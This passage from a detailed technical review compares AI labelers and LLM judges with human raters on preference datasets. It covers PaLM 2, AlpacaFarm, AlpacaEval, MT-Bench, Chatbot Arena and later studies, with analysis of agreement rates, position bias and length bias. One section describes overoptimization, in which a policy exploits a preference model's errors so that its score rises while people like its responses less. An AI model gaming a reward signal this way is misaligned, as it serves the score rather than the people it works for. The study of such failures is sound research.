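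The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and the hired raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured both rates on pairs of summaries written by a single model with 1.3 billion parameters. They left out comparisons on which someone had no preference and counted all the others, regardless of how confident anyone was.

| Who agreed with whom | Which pairs | Agreement |
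|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other | Both summaries from one 1.3B model | 73% (±4) |
| Hired raters with researchers | Both summaries from one 1.3B model | 77% (±2) |
| Hired raters with researchers | Training data | 73% (±3) |
| Hired raters with each other | Training data | 72% |
| PaLM 2 L with a hired rater | Training data, high confidence only | 78.0% |

The closest human equivalent to L's task is one hired rater predicting another's choice, which succeeds 72% of the time. L's score is six points higher, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 72% includes all the close calls that Lee and colleagues removed before testing L.

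How often people agree on these summaries depends heavily on which pair they are comparing. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe two pairs from the dataset that received 22 votes each. Raters split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States. They voted 22 to 0 on summaries of a post about dating a married man, where the losing summary was garbled.

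*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports how often trained preference models matched the human choice at each confidence level on the same dataset, which gives some idea of how much the confidence filter matters. The table averages the match rates for the levels in each group without weighting them by number of pairs.

| Rater's confidence | 1B preference model | 6.9B preference model |
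|---|---|---|
| High (1, 2, 8, 9) | 66.6% | 74.6% |
| Medium (3, 7) | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| Low (4, 6) | 57.2% | 58.5% |
| All pairs | 62.8% | 68.9% |

For the larger model, keeping only high-confidence pairs raises agreement by almost six points, about the same as L's apparent lead over a hired rater. The paper treats a rating of 1 as very low confidence and describes the high accuracy at that rating as puzzling. The accuracy makes sense if ratings at both ends of the scale indicate certainty, which is how Lee and colleagues interpret the scale.

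The filter, which excludes three quarters of the dataset, also makes size look more important. Between the 1B and 6.9B models, agreement rose by about eight points on high-confidence pairs but only about one point on low-confidence pairs. The 15-point spread between XS and L therefore probably overstates the difference on the full dataset.

A fair comparison needs the rate at which humans agree with each other on high-confidence pairs, and the nearest available figure is 80%. Stiennon and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each rater so that the labels above it would agree with the researchers' labels 80% of the time on average. Lee and colleagues applied the same cutoffs to every rater, so their pairs are not exactly the same. The researchers may also have been easier to agree with than another hired rater. Still, the figure suggests that L was roughly level with people, perhaps slightly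 below them, and not ahead. If human-human agreement on the filtered pairs really was 80%, the bounds in the previous section would put the ceiling between 80% and 89%, which is 2 to 11 points above L's score.

### What the weaker labels did to the policy

To test how using a small labeler affects training, Lee and colleagues labeled the full training data once with PaLM 2 L and once with PaLM 2 XS. They trained a preference model on each set of labels, then used each preference model to train a policy. The preference models and policies all started from PaLM 2 XS, so only the labeler's size changed.

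| | XS labels | L labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler's agreement with human raters | 62.7% | 78.0% |
| Preference model's agreement on held-out human labels | 66.4% | 74.2% |
| Policy's win rate against the baseline | 68% | 71% |
| Win rate adjusted for length | 59% | 59% |

The baseline was PaLM 2 XS after training on Reddit summaries but before any preference training. The gap was 15.3 points between the labelers, 7.8 points between the preference models, and 3 points between the policies. The 3-point gap has a p-value of 0.07, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the policies were equally good. Lee and colleagues treat it as not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the policies were equal. The p-value implies a 95% range from about zero to six points in favor of L.

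Length complicates the comparison, since raters tend to prefer longer summaries and preference training made the summaries longer. Summaries from the policy trained on L's labels averaged 164 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. When the researchers estimated how often each policy would win if its summaries were as long as the baseline's, the three-point difference disappeared. They caution that this correction assumes their statistical model accurately describes the effect of length.

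How the preference models were trained may explain part of the shrinkage. When XS favored the second position in both orders, averaging often produced a label close to 50-50. The agreement score counts such a label as fully right or fully wrong, but training on it only pushes the preference model to rate the two summaries about equally. The preference model also isn't given the order of the pair, so it cannot learn to favor a position. Errors caused by position therefore act more like noise, which a large dataset can average out, whereas a systematic preference for the wrong kind of summary would have been more harmful.

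In another experiment, Lee and colleagues had the same small labeler, XS, rate each new summary from 1 to 10 during training instead of comparing pairs, and used the rating directly as the reward. The resulting policy beat the baseline 74% of the time, or 65% after the length adjustment. Raters preferred it to the policy trained on XS's pairwise labels 60% of the time. The researchers credit the improvement to skipping the preference model, which loses information and becomes outdated as the policy changes. Another possible reason is that a labeler that sees one summary at a time can't favor a summary because of its position.

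Agreement is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the final policy, at least when comparing labelers. In the same paper, a prompt change that raised L's agreement by only 1.9 points produced a policy that raters preferred 59% of the time over the one trained with the old prompt. The preferred policy's preference model was also less accurate on human labels, at 74.2% against 77.9%.

### Later measurements on the same summaries

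It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment with prompted models of known sizes. Repeating it exactly may be impossible because, as Lee and colleagues warn, the PaLM 2 models available through Google's cloud service can change.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) later reported agreement on the same dataset of Reddit summaries for four Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained these labelers rather than prompting them. They gave each model a new output layer that scores a response, trained the whole model on a portion of the human labels, normally 30%, and had it label the rest. From the smallest model to the largest, agreement was 60.7%, 61.0%, 61.6% and 62.9%, so a fourteenfold increase in size added 2.2 points.

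This curve is much flatter than the one for prompted PaLM 2 models, probably for at least two reasons. Training removes failures to follow the prompt, which are more common in small models, and Afzali and colleagues did not restrict the data to high-confidence pairs. Disagreement among human raters is an unlikely cause. Hired raters agreed with each other 72% of the time on this dataset, and the 6.9B preference model in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reached 68.9%, so the Qwen models leveled off well below the agreement that was possible.

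As with PaLM 2, low agreement did not make the small models useless for training. Tao and Li (2024) found in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* that the labeler's size had little effect on how useful its feedback was, and that feedback from weak models could match or exceed human labels. Afzali and colleagues got further improvements by giving more weight to the labels on which a small model was most confident. In one experiment with chatbot conversations, they trained a labeler with 125 million parameters on 30% of the human labels. A policy trained on its weighted labels did better than one trained on the full set of human labels. However, Afzali and colleagues judged the policies with another preference model, whereas Lee and colleagues used human raters.

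## Simulated annotators compared with crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built AI labelers to stand in for crowdworkers on general chat requests, a broader task than summarizing Reddit posts. Researchers could then try out training methods without paying people for every experiment. The models are obsolete, but the team collected several human votes per item and tested many labelers on the same items, which makes it possible to separate a labeler's consistent errors from its inconsistent ones.

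### Thirteen labelers and sixteen crowdworkers

Dubois and colleagues built 13 labelers, which they call simulated annotators, from three OpenAI models. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older instruction-tuned model. Labelers that shared a model differed in the number of worked examples, the output format and how many pairs they received at once. One GPT-4 prompt asked the model to prefer long responses, and another asked it to prefer short ones.

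ChatGPT was the hardest model to use because it often answered that neither response was better, although it was instructed to choose one. The team worked around this by lowering the probability of words such as "Neither", or by asking for a short explanation followed by a true-or-false field.

The pool of 13 AI labelers agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time and cost $12 per 1,000 labels, compared with $300 for crowdworkers. A fourth crowdworker agreed with the majority 66% of the time, and the best single GPT-4 prompt agreed 68% of the time. Because the fourth crowdworker was also compared with a majority vote, this comparison between humans and AI is fairer than the one available for PaLM 2.

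On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 34 candidates took a test of 25 comparisons on which most of the paper's five student authors had agreed, and the team hired the 16 who matched the authors more than 70% of the time. Someone guessing at random would pass about 2% of the time, and someone who agreed with the authors on 65% of such pairs would pass about 31% of the time. The test therefore probably excluded some attentive people with different tastes as well as careless ones, and excluding either group raises human-human agreement.

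During the labeling, the team also compared each worker with GPT-4 and dropped one who agreed with it only about half the time. Using the model under test to screen workers is circular, because it removes labels that the model would have failed to match. The effect is probably small. If that worker had supplied a sixteenth of the labels, keeping those labels would have lowered GPT-4's average agreement with a single label by about one percentage point. If the worker was guessing, it would have lowered human-human agreement too.

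Crowdworkers could not call a tie, but they could mark a response as only slightly better, which they did for about 18% of the training labels. These votes counted the same as any others, so the dataset includes close calls like those Lee and colleagues filtered out of the summary data. This helps explain why every annotator's agreement score is so much lower than the 78% for PaLM 2 L.

### A ranking of models and prompts

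The same group then built AlpacaEval, a tool that ranks chat models by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to those of a reference model. To choose the judge, they collected four crowdworker votes on each of about 650 pairs and tried many candidates. They scored each candidate against the majority of three votes, and each crowdworker's vote against the majority of the other three. The scores below come from PyPI's *AlpacaEval*, the software's page on the Python package index, in a version dated August 2024 in piwheels' *alpaca-eval*.

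| Labeler | Agreement with the crowdworkers' majority | Chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval prompt | 69.2% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 79% |
| GPT-4, shared prompt | 66.9% | 65% |
| GPT-4, AlpacaFarm prompt | 66.4% | 60% |
| One crowdworker | 65.7% | 64% |
| Claude, shared prompt | 65.3% | 66% |
| Davinci003, shared prompt | 64.1% | 70% |
| Rule: always the longer answer | 62.2% | 100% |
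| ChatGPT, shared prompt | 57.3% | 59% |

With 650 pairs, the margin of error on a single score is up to 3.6 points either way. Comparisons between labelers are somewhat more precise because all of them judged the same pairs, but the order of the middle rows is still uncertain. GPT-4's lead of 3.5 points over a crowdworker is also uncertain, because the developers chose GPT-4's prompt after trying several on these votes, and picking the best of several scores tends to select one that is high partly by chance.

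Four of these models used nearly the same prompt, which comes closest to a controlled comparison. GPT-4, Claude and Davinci003 scored within three points of each other. Changing the prompt made a bigger difference. In an earlier PyPI release of *AlpacaEval*, GPT-4's agreement ranged from 63.2% to 71.0% across prompts. The lowest score came from a prompt that asked GPT-4 to grade each answer from 1 to 10 and did not randomize the order of the answers. The highest came from a version of the AlpacaEval prompt with structured output. Still, Dubois and colleagues found that the underlying model was the largest source of differences between labelers in their pool, so two GPT-4 prompts tend to give similar labels even when one scores higher.

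These results don't show how agreement changes with model size. Llama 3 70B is the only model in the table with a published parameter count, and Meta released it about a year after GPT-4. The PyPI page lists one smaller open model, Guanaco 33B, among those tested with the shared prompt, but gives no score for it. The developers also left out most labelers that fell short of their standards for agreement, consistency and length bias, so if small models did badly, the table would not show it.

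ChatGPT's position shows that general ability predicts the ranking poorly. The GPT-4 judge preferred ChatGPT's answers to Davinci003's 86.1% of the time, yet Davinci003 matched the crowdworkers 6.8 percentage points more often as a labeler. ChatGPT's score was low partly because of the output format, and it rose to about 60% with structured output. Davinci003 may also have been at a disadvantage, because it was the reference model and every pair included one of its answers. Dubois and colleagues found that labelers tend to favor answers from their own model.

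### Always choosing the longer answer

The table's rule of picking the longer answer has no parameters and uses only the answers' lengths. It matches the crowdworkers' majority 62.2% of the time, better than ChatGPT and only 3.5 points below a person. That is 12 points above chance, compared with 19 for GPT-4.

The length rule is much worse at ranking models. The developers ranked nine models by each labeler's preferences and compared the result with a ranking based on crowdworkers' votes. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.97 for GPT-4 with the AlpacaEval prompt, 0.85 for Davinci003 and 0.27 for the length rule. Nine models are too few for precise correlations, but the gap between Davinci003 and the length rule is large, even though their agreement scores differ by only 1.9 points. Labelers with similar agreement scores can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

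The developers advise against judges that pick the longer answer more than about 70% of the time. The GPT-4 prompt with 71.0% human agreement exceeds that limit, picking the longer answer 75% of the time. The default at the time was the prompt with 69.2% agreement. The developers suspect that the crowdworkers favored longer answers because of how the team collected the labels, and that this preference doesn't reflect what people really want. They also noticed that the crowdworkers often put style ahead of factual accuracy.

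It is harder to say how often a good labeler should pick the longer answer. Individual crowdworkers picked it 64% of the time, but a labeler that predicts the majority should pick it more often than an individual does. If 64% of people favored the longer answer on every pair, the majority of a large panel would favor it every time. Llama 3 70B picked the longer answer 79% of the time, which may partly reflect correct prediction of the majority and partly an excessive bias toward length. The agreement score does not distinguish between the two.

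Policies trained on these preferences wrote longer responses. In AlpacaFarm, the average response grew from 278 characters before preference training to 683 after one run on crowdworkers' labels, and AI labels had a similar effect. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model answered in one sentence that the German people had. A policy trained on AI labels wrote a long history, which falsely claimed that the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". The policy trained on crowdworkers' labels was more accurate, but wrongly described Otto von Bismarck as the mayor.

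### Consistent and inconsistent errors

AlpacaEval splits each labeler's errors into bias and variance, though its definitions differ from the usual statistical ones. Variance is how often one label differs from the majority of three other labels from the same source. These other labels come from different people for crowdworkers, and from repeated runs with the answers in random order for a model. Bias is how often the majority of four labels from the source differs from the majority of the four crowdworkers' labels.

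| Labeler | Agreement | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval prompt | 69.2% | 28.4% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5% | 32.3% | 8.2% |
| One crowdworker | 65.7% | 0% by definition | 34.3% |
| Rule: always the longer answer | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0% |
| ChatGPT, shared prompt | 57.3% | 39.4% | 34.1% |

GPT-4 scores higher than a crowdworker because it is more consistent. Its usual choice differs from the human majority on 28% of pairs, but it makes that choice most of the time, while individual people often disagree with their own group's majority. Consistency alone is not enough for a high score, as the length rule shows. ChatGPT's labels vary about as much as those of a crowd of different people, and its usual choice often differs from the crowd's.

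GPT-4 ran at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly deterministic, so its variance probably comes almost entirely from the order in which the answers were shown. When order determines the label for a pair, one run will differ from the majority of three others half the time. A variance of 14.6% would then mean that order determined the label for about 29% of pairs.

Taking the majority of four GPT-4 runs raised agreement with the crowdworkers' majority by only 2.4 points over a single run, to 71.6%. The same method with ChatGPT reached 60.6%, still below the length rule. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from a consistent difference between the model's choices and the crowd's.

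However, the 28% overstates how far GPT-4 is from people's shared preference, because four votes do not measure that preference well. The developers acknowledge this, and the leave-one-out score makes it possible to estimate the size of the problem. Suppose that raters vote independently and split in the same proportion on every pair. A score of 65.7% then implies that each rater picks the popular answer 73.8% of the time. The majority of four raters, with ties broken at random, picks it 83% of the time. Two separate panels of four would therefore agree on

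$$0.83^2+0.17^2\approx 0.72$$

of the pairs and disagree on 28%, about the same as GPT-4 and the panel. If some pairs divide people more than others, two panels would disagree even more often, on up to 34% of pairs.

GPT-4's usual choice thus matched the panel's about as often as a second panel of four crowdworkers would have. Adding people to the second panel would bring it closer to the popular answer, the one most crowdworkers would give, but adding runs of GPT-4 would not. On the same assumptions, a labeler that always gave the popular answer would match the panel up to 83% of the time, so GPT-4 may have had room to improve by as much as 11 points.

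### Adding noise to the training labels

Dubois and colleagues deliberately made the labelers they used for training less accurate. They wanted experiments with AI labels to reproduce what happens with human labels, including a common failure called overoptimization. As training raises a policy's preference-model score, its responses improve at first. Later, the policy exploits the preference model's mistakes, so the score keeps rising while people like the responses less.

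AlpacaFarm found this pattern with crowdworkers' labels, but not with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, where the win rate kept rising throughout training. A researcher who relied on the GPT-4 labels would have trained for too long and picked the wrong method. The GPT-4 experiment strongly favored generating 1,024 responses and keeping the highest-scoring one, while crowdworkers preferred the results of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

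Dubois and colleagues suspected that the GPT-4 labels were too consistent. They used the varied pool of 13 labelers instead and flipped 25% of its labels at random. By a simple calculation, this cuts the pool's agreement with the crowdworkers' majority from 65% to

$$0.75\times0.65+0.25\times0.35=57.5\%.$$

Overoptimization then appeared, and further tests showed that the flipped labels mattered more than the variety of labelers. The simulator also ranked training methods and existing models much as the crowdworkers did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 when counting only the methods that the team trained with both simulated and human feedback.

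AlpacaFarm used 25% noise because it was the lowest of several levels tested that produced overoptimization, not because it estimates how often people contradict themselves. The noisy labels had a variance of 43%, compared with 35% for the human labels.

Lower agreement made the labels better for predicting which training method would work with people, but worse for training a policy that people like. AlpacaFarm tested the effect on policies by training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO on different sets of labels. Crowdworkers then compared each version's responses to 805 requests with Davinci003's.

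| Labels used in training | Agreement with the crowdworkers' majority | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 66% | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 50% |
| Noisy pool | about 57.5% | 43% |
| None (before preference training) | | 44% |

The margin of error for a difference between two of these win rates is about five points. GPT-4's labels were therefore clearly better than the noisy pool's, which brought no measurable improvement over the starting model. Human labels outperformed GPT-4's by five points, which is a borderline difference.

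If that advantage is real, the agreement rates did not show it, since the two kinds of label scored within a point of each other. One likely reason is that the crowdworkers' scattered errors partly canceled out over 10,000 training pairs, while GPT-4's consistent errors did not. Another is that the judges came from the same group of workers that supplied the human labels, so a policy trained on those labels could learn the group's tastes.

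However, random errors cancel only with enough data. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random halves the better response's average advantage in the labels, so a preference model needs roughly four times as many pairs to learn that advantage equally well. The Reddit dataset is about nine times as large as this one, which may be one reason the weak PaLM 2 XS labels still produced a useful policy there.

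It is unclear how much of the seven-point gap came from the added noise and how much from weaker models. Eight of the 13 labelers in the pool used ChatGPT or Davinci003, which are weaker labelers than GPT-4, and crowdworkers did not judge a policy trained on the pool's labels without the flips.

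## AI judges compared with expert and public votes in MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

AlpacaFarm used paid crowdworkers who had passed a screening. Zheng and colleagues instead compared AI judges with graduate students, who voted on answers to a fixed set of questions (MT-Bench), and with anonymous website visitors, who voted on answers to their own questions (Chatbot Arena). The AI judges date from 2023, but Chatbot Arena has kept collecting votes, so researchers can test much newer judges against the same kind of human label.

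### Two groups of voters

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, spread evenly over eight categories such as writing, math and coding. One asks for a travel post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, and three 13-billion-parameter models (Vicuna, Alpaca and LLaMA). The 58 raters, mostly graduate students, earned about $35 an hour. Each judged at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues call them experts because they were more skilled than typical crowdworkers, but they were not specialists like the dietitians who checked GPT-4's diet advice.

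On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any request and gets answers from two models that the site picks. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor can vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterward. Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 of the 30,000 votes that the site collected in its first month. The sample came from 2,114 IP addresses.

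Arena visitors know what they wanted from their own requests, while MT-Bench raters can only guess what the requester wanted. But nobody checks that the visitors read both answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) analyzed the site after it had collected over 240,000 votes and found that the public's votes agreed well with expert raters' votes.

### GPT-4 and the graduate students

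| Who agreed with whom on MT-Bench | First turn, with ties | First turn, without ties | Second turn, with ties | Second turn, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" is best known for its first-turn figures without ties, in which GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. The lead is small and depends on which votes are counted. On the second turn with ties included, GPT-4 was one point behind. The 81% first-turn agreement between people comes from only 479 pairs of votes, so its margin of error is about 3.5 points.

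A stricter measure is the share of all vote pairs in which both sides picked a winner and picked the same one. On the first turn, GPT-4 and a person were both decisive in 859 of 1,343 cases, which gives

$$0.85\times\frac{859}{1343}\approx 54\%.$$

The same calculation for two people gives $0.81\times479/721$, which is also 54%. On the second turn, both figures are 55%. By this measure, GPT-4 agreed with the graduate students as often as they agreed with each other.

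Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the majority of human votes on each item. With ties excluded, GPT-4 matched the first-turn majority 85% of the time, compared with 90% for individual raters. With ties included, the figures were 67% and 81%. By this measure, GPT-4 seems to trail a typical rater by 5 to 14 percentage points.

That gap comes mostly from how few votes there were. GPT-4's comparison with individuals used 1,343 votes and its comparison with majorities used 821 items, or about 1.6 votes per item. The "majority" was often one or two people, so it was barely easier for GPT-4 to match than a single vote. The human score, as noted earlier, counts each rater's own vote toward the majority. With panels of two or three people, two options, and a split vote counted as half a match, a rater's average agreement with that majority is

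$$\frac{1+H}{2},$$

where $H$ is the agreement between two people. An $H$ of 81% gives 90.5%, and an $H$ of 63% gives 81.5%, almost exactly the reported scores. The human score against the majority therefore adds next to nothing to the 81% and 63% already in the table. A leave-one-out comparison would have been fairer, but with so few votes per item it would have had little to work with.

### When raters saw GPT-4's reasons

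When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the voting page showed the rater GPT-4's written judgment. Raters called the judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

This suggests that some disagreement came from raters overlooking something, which fits the idea that human labels contain correctable errors. If the 66% agreement with ties counts the original votes, changing 34% of the disagreeing votes would raise it to about 78%. But the procedure could only move raters toward GPT-4, because those who already agreed with it never saw an argument for the other answer. Nobody saw a well-written argument for a wrong choice, either. Some of the 34% may have changed their votes because the explanation was fluent, and the experiment has no control group to show how many.

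### Dropping ties hides the differences between judges

On the Arena votes, Zheng and colleagues tested three judges, again counting a change of answer between the two orders as a tie.

| Judge | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties | Both decisive and in agreement, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 64% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 54% | 42% |
| Claude-v1 | 84% | 53% | 40% |

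Without ties, the three judges have nearly the same agreement rates. With ties, GPT-4 leads by 10 or 11 points, except in the last column, where it leads by 13 to 15. The order of GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 also reverses, but a one-point difference between them means little with or without ties.

The weaker judges contradicted themselves more often when the order of the answers was swapped, and agreement rates that exclude ties also exclude those contradictions. GPT-4 and the visitor both picked a winner on 63% of pairs, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for Claude-v1. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice and asked the judges to compare the two similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75% of cases.

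The rule that includes ties also slightly inflates agreement for the weaker judges. The share of pairs counted as ties for both judge and visitor (the second-to-last column minus the last) is 9% for GPT-4, 12% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Claude-v1. Some of these count as agreement only because the judge gave contradictory verdicts on a pair the visitor rated a tie.

Contradictory verdicts matter more when a developer needs a label for every pair and so cannot throw them out. Averaging the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did, would give each of these pairs a label, probably the correct one more than half the time. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as labelers is therefore probably larger than the 4 points in the first column and smaller than the 13 in the last.

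Dropping ties also changes the mix of questions. In another of the paper's position-bias tests, verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers changed on 86% of math and coding questions, but on only 42% of writing and 36% of humanities questions. A score without ties therefore gives less weight to the open-ended questions, where people's preferences matter most. Even the consistent verdicts may be inaccurate, since the paper warns that confident verdicts on math and coding were often wrong.

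These comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of size because none of the three judges has a published parameter count. Zheng and colleagues also tested one model of known size, Vicuna-13B. Depending on the prompt, it kept the same verdict only 11% to 16% of the time when the two answers were swapped, and 23% to 79% of its outputs did not follow the required format. Further training on Arena votes fixed most of these problems, so they don't show that 13 billion parameters are too few for a judge.

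### Agreement falls as the compared models get closer

Zheng and colleagues also calculated GPT-4's agreement with people separately for each pair of models, leaving out ties. Agreement rose from 70% for the most closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal. Position bias shrank as the gap between models grew. When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 67.5% of the time for GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and 98.8% of the time for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B.

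A judge can easily agree with people when one model is much stronger than the other. If people prefer the stronger model's answer 95% of the time, a rule that always picks that model will match them 95% of the time without reading either answer. When the models are equally good, always picking the same one matches people only 50% of the time. The 85% agreement on MT-Bench is therefore an average that depends on which models were paired. Many of the pairs matched GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 against a 13-billion-parameter model that people rarely preferred. LLaMA-13B won at most 15% of its comparisons in any category.

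Today's leading models are much closer in quality than GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B were, so the low end of that range is now the relevant one. The same is true in training, where developers often compare two responses from the same model. A judge that agreed with human raters 85% of the time in 2023 could agree 70% of the time on current pairs without getting worse.

### Votes on stronger models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a harder test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Its human preference set has 16,038 Arena votes by 6,120 people, in more than 121 languages. The votes compare 20 popular models that ranked high on Arena, and each model appears about equally often. Frick and colleagues excluded tie votes when they calculated accuracy.

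Most judges were tested with two prompts, one from AlpacaEval and one from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced in 2024. With the Arena-Hard prompt, the judge writes its own answer to the request before comparing the two responses.

| Judge | Arena-Hard prompt | AlpacaEval prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.5% | 62.8% |
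| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.0% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Rule: always the longer answer | 59.8% | 59.8% |

GPT-4o scored 19 points lower than the 87% GPT-4 reached on the 2023 votes, even though it is a later and stronger model. This is partly because GPT-4o judged closer comparisons, and partly because the 87% excluded every pair on which GPT-4 gave inconsistent verdicts.

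The table includes two pairs of larger and smaller models, each pair from a single developer, though again without published sizes. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 1.2 points with one prompt and 4.4 with the other. With the same two prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.7 and 1.1 points, respectively. Changing the prompt widened one gap and narrowed the other, so a single prompt could easily have given a misleading estimate of the effect of size.

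All the judges did poorly when the visitor had preferred the shorter answer. With the Arena-Hard prompt, GPT-4o picked that answer 52.7% of the time, GPT-4o mini 50.1% and Llama 3.1 70B 45.3%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, at 59.9%. If most people like longer answers, even an ideal labeler would do worse than usual on these pairs, but scores this close to 50% suggest that length accounts for a good part of the agreement on other pairs.

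LMSYS reports a much higher figure, 89.1% agreement between Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, but this compares rankings of models rather than individual judgments. For each pair of models that Arena's votes separate with confidence, the benchmark gets 1 point for confidently ranking them in the same order, 0 for failing to separate them, and −1 for the opposite order. Each model is ranked on its answers to 500 requests, so many of the judge's errors cancel out. The score was 89.1% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 66.7% with Claude 3 Opus.

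Frick and colleagues used nine preference models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, put the copies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes. A preference model's accuracy on the individual PPE votes predicted how well people liked the copy it had trained, but its ability to rank the 20 models correctly had almost no correlation with that outcome. Nine is a small sample, and these were trained preference models, but the finding goes against the PaLM 2 experiment, where a 15-point gap in agreement made little difference to the policy.

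### Judges of known size on the same votes

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran open models on about 10,200 of the PPE votes, showing each pair once in a random order. Llama 3.1 8B matched 56.4% of the votes, Llama 3.3 70B matched 65.9%, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, matched 68.0%. The margin of sampling error is about one percentage point.

The smallest model did worse than always choosing the longer answer. Agreement rose by about 3 points per doubling from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and by about 0.6 per doubling from 70 to 671 billion. The largest model also comes from a different developer and produces long reasoning before its verdict, so size alone may have contributed even less to the second increase. Some of the first increase was due to differences in training, since the gap between the two Llama models shrank from 9.5 points to 6 after Whitehouse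 and colleagues trained both to judge.

The most detailed comparison, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested seven sizes of Qwen3.5, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in February 2026. It used 1,000 PPE votes, 449 Arena-Expert votes, and 1,000 votes from a newer Arena release. That release covers 53 models and 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026). The last column of the table pools the three sets.

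| Qwen3.5 model | Parameters active per token | Arena 2025 | PPE | Arena-Expert | All 2,449 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.8B | 47.2% | 48.9% | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| 2B | 2B | 51.6% | 53.6% | 50.6% | 52.2% |
| 4B | 4B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 59.2% | 62.8% |
| 9B | 9B | 61.4% | 65.0% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| 27B | 27B | 65.1% | 67.2% | 62.6% | 65.5% |
| 122B | 10B | 61.3% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 63.4% |
| 397B | 17B | 61.7% | 66.2% | 63.7% | 63.9% |

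Agreement rises by more than 10 points between 2 and 4 billion parameters, but by only 1.1 points between 4 and 397 billion, which is less than the pooled margin of error of about 2 points. Position bias probably explains much of the first increase. When Cao and colleagues asked about single qualities such as clarity, the two smallest models chose the second response about 80% of the time, regardless of which response was placed second.

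The 27B model's lead over the two larger ones calls for caution because Cao and colleagues used that model to screen the dataset, based on whether its judgments stayed the same when the answers were swapped. If they kept the stable pairs, they removed cases the 27B model was likely to get wrong. The two largest models are also mixtures of experts. When all seven models are ranked by active rather than total parameters, agreement rises at each step, from 48.2% to 65.5%. This is consistent with active parameters mattering more for judging, but the differences above 4 billion active parameters are too small to confirm it.

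Agreement with human raters doesn't rise with size among other developers' models either. On the same pooled votes, Gemma 4 31B reached 67.0% agreement and Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, reached 65.4%.

The same study found a much stranger result on MT-Bench votes, where Qwen3.5 2B matched 65.0% and the 397B model only 51.3%. Norman and colleagues had measured 81.0% on MT-Bench for the older Qwen 3 8B. The 397B model's low score probably wasn't due to a lack of ability. Cao and colleagues also had each judge compare the answers on 87 separate qualities, and a simple formula fitted to the 397B model's comparisons matched 80.2% of the votes. Those comparisons therefore contained most of the information needed, and something went wrong with the overall verdict. For that verdict, Cao and colleagues showed each pair in only one order and counted unreadable outputs as errors, either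 of which could have contributed to the low score.

### Whether 65% to 70% is the limit

On Arena votes, good judges of very different sizes agree with people about 60% to 70% of the time, and with each other more often. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared three recent judges on 27,734 human preferences, after removing requests with an objectively correct answer. The judges agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 80% of the time. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the second response in more than 60% of cases, so position bias still occurs in recent models.

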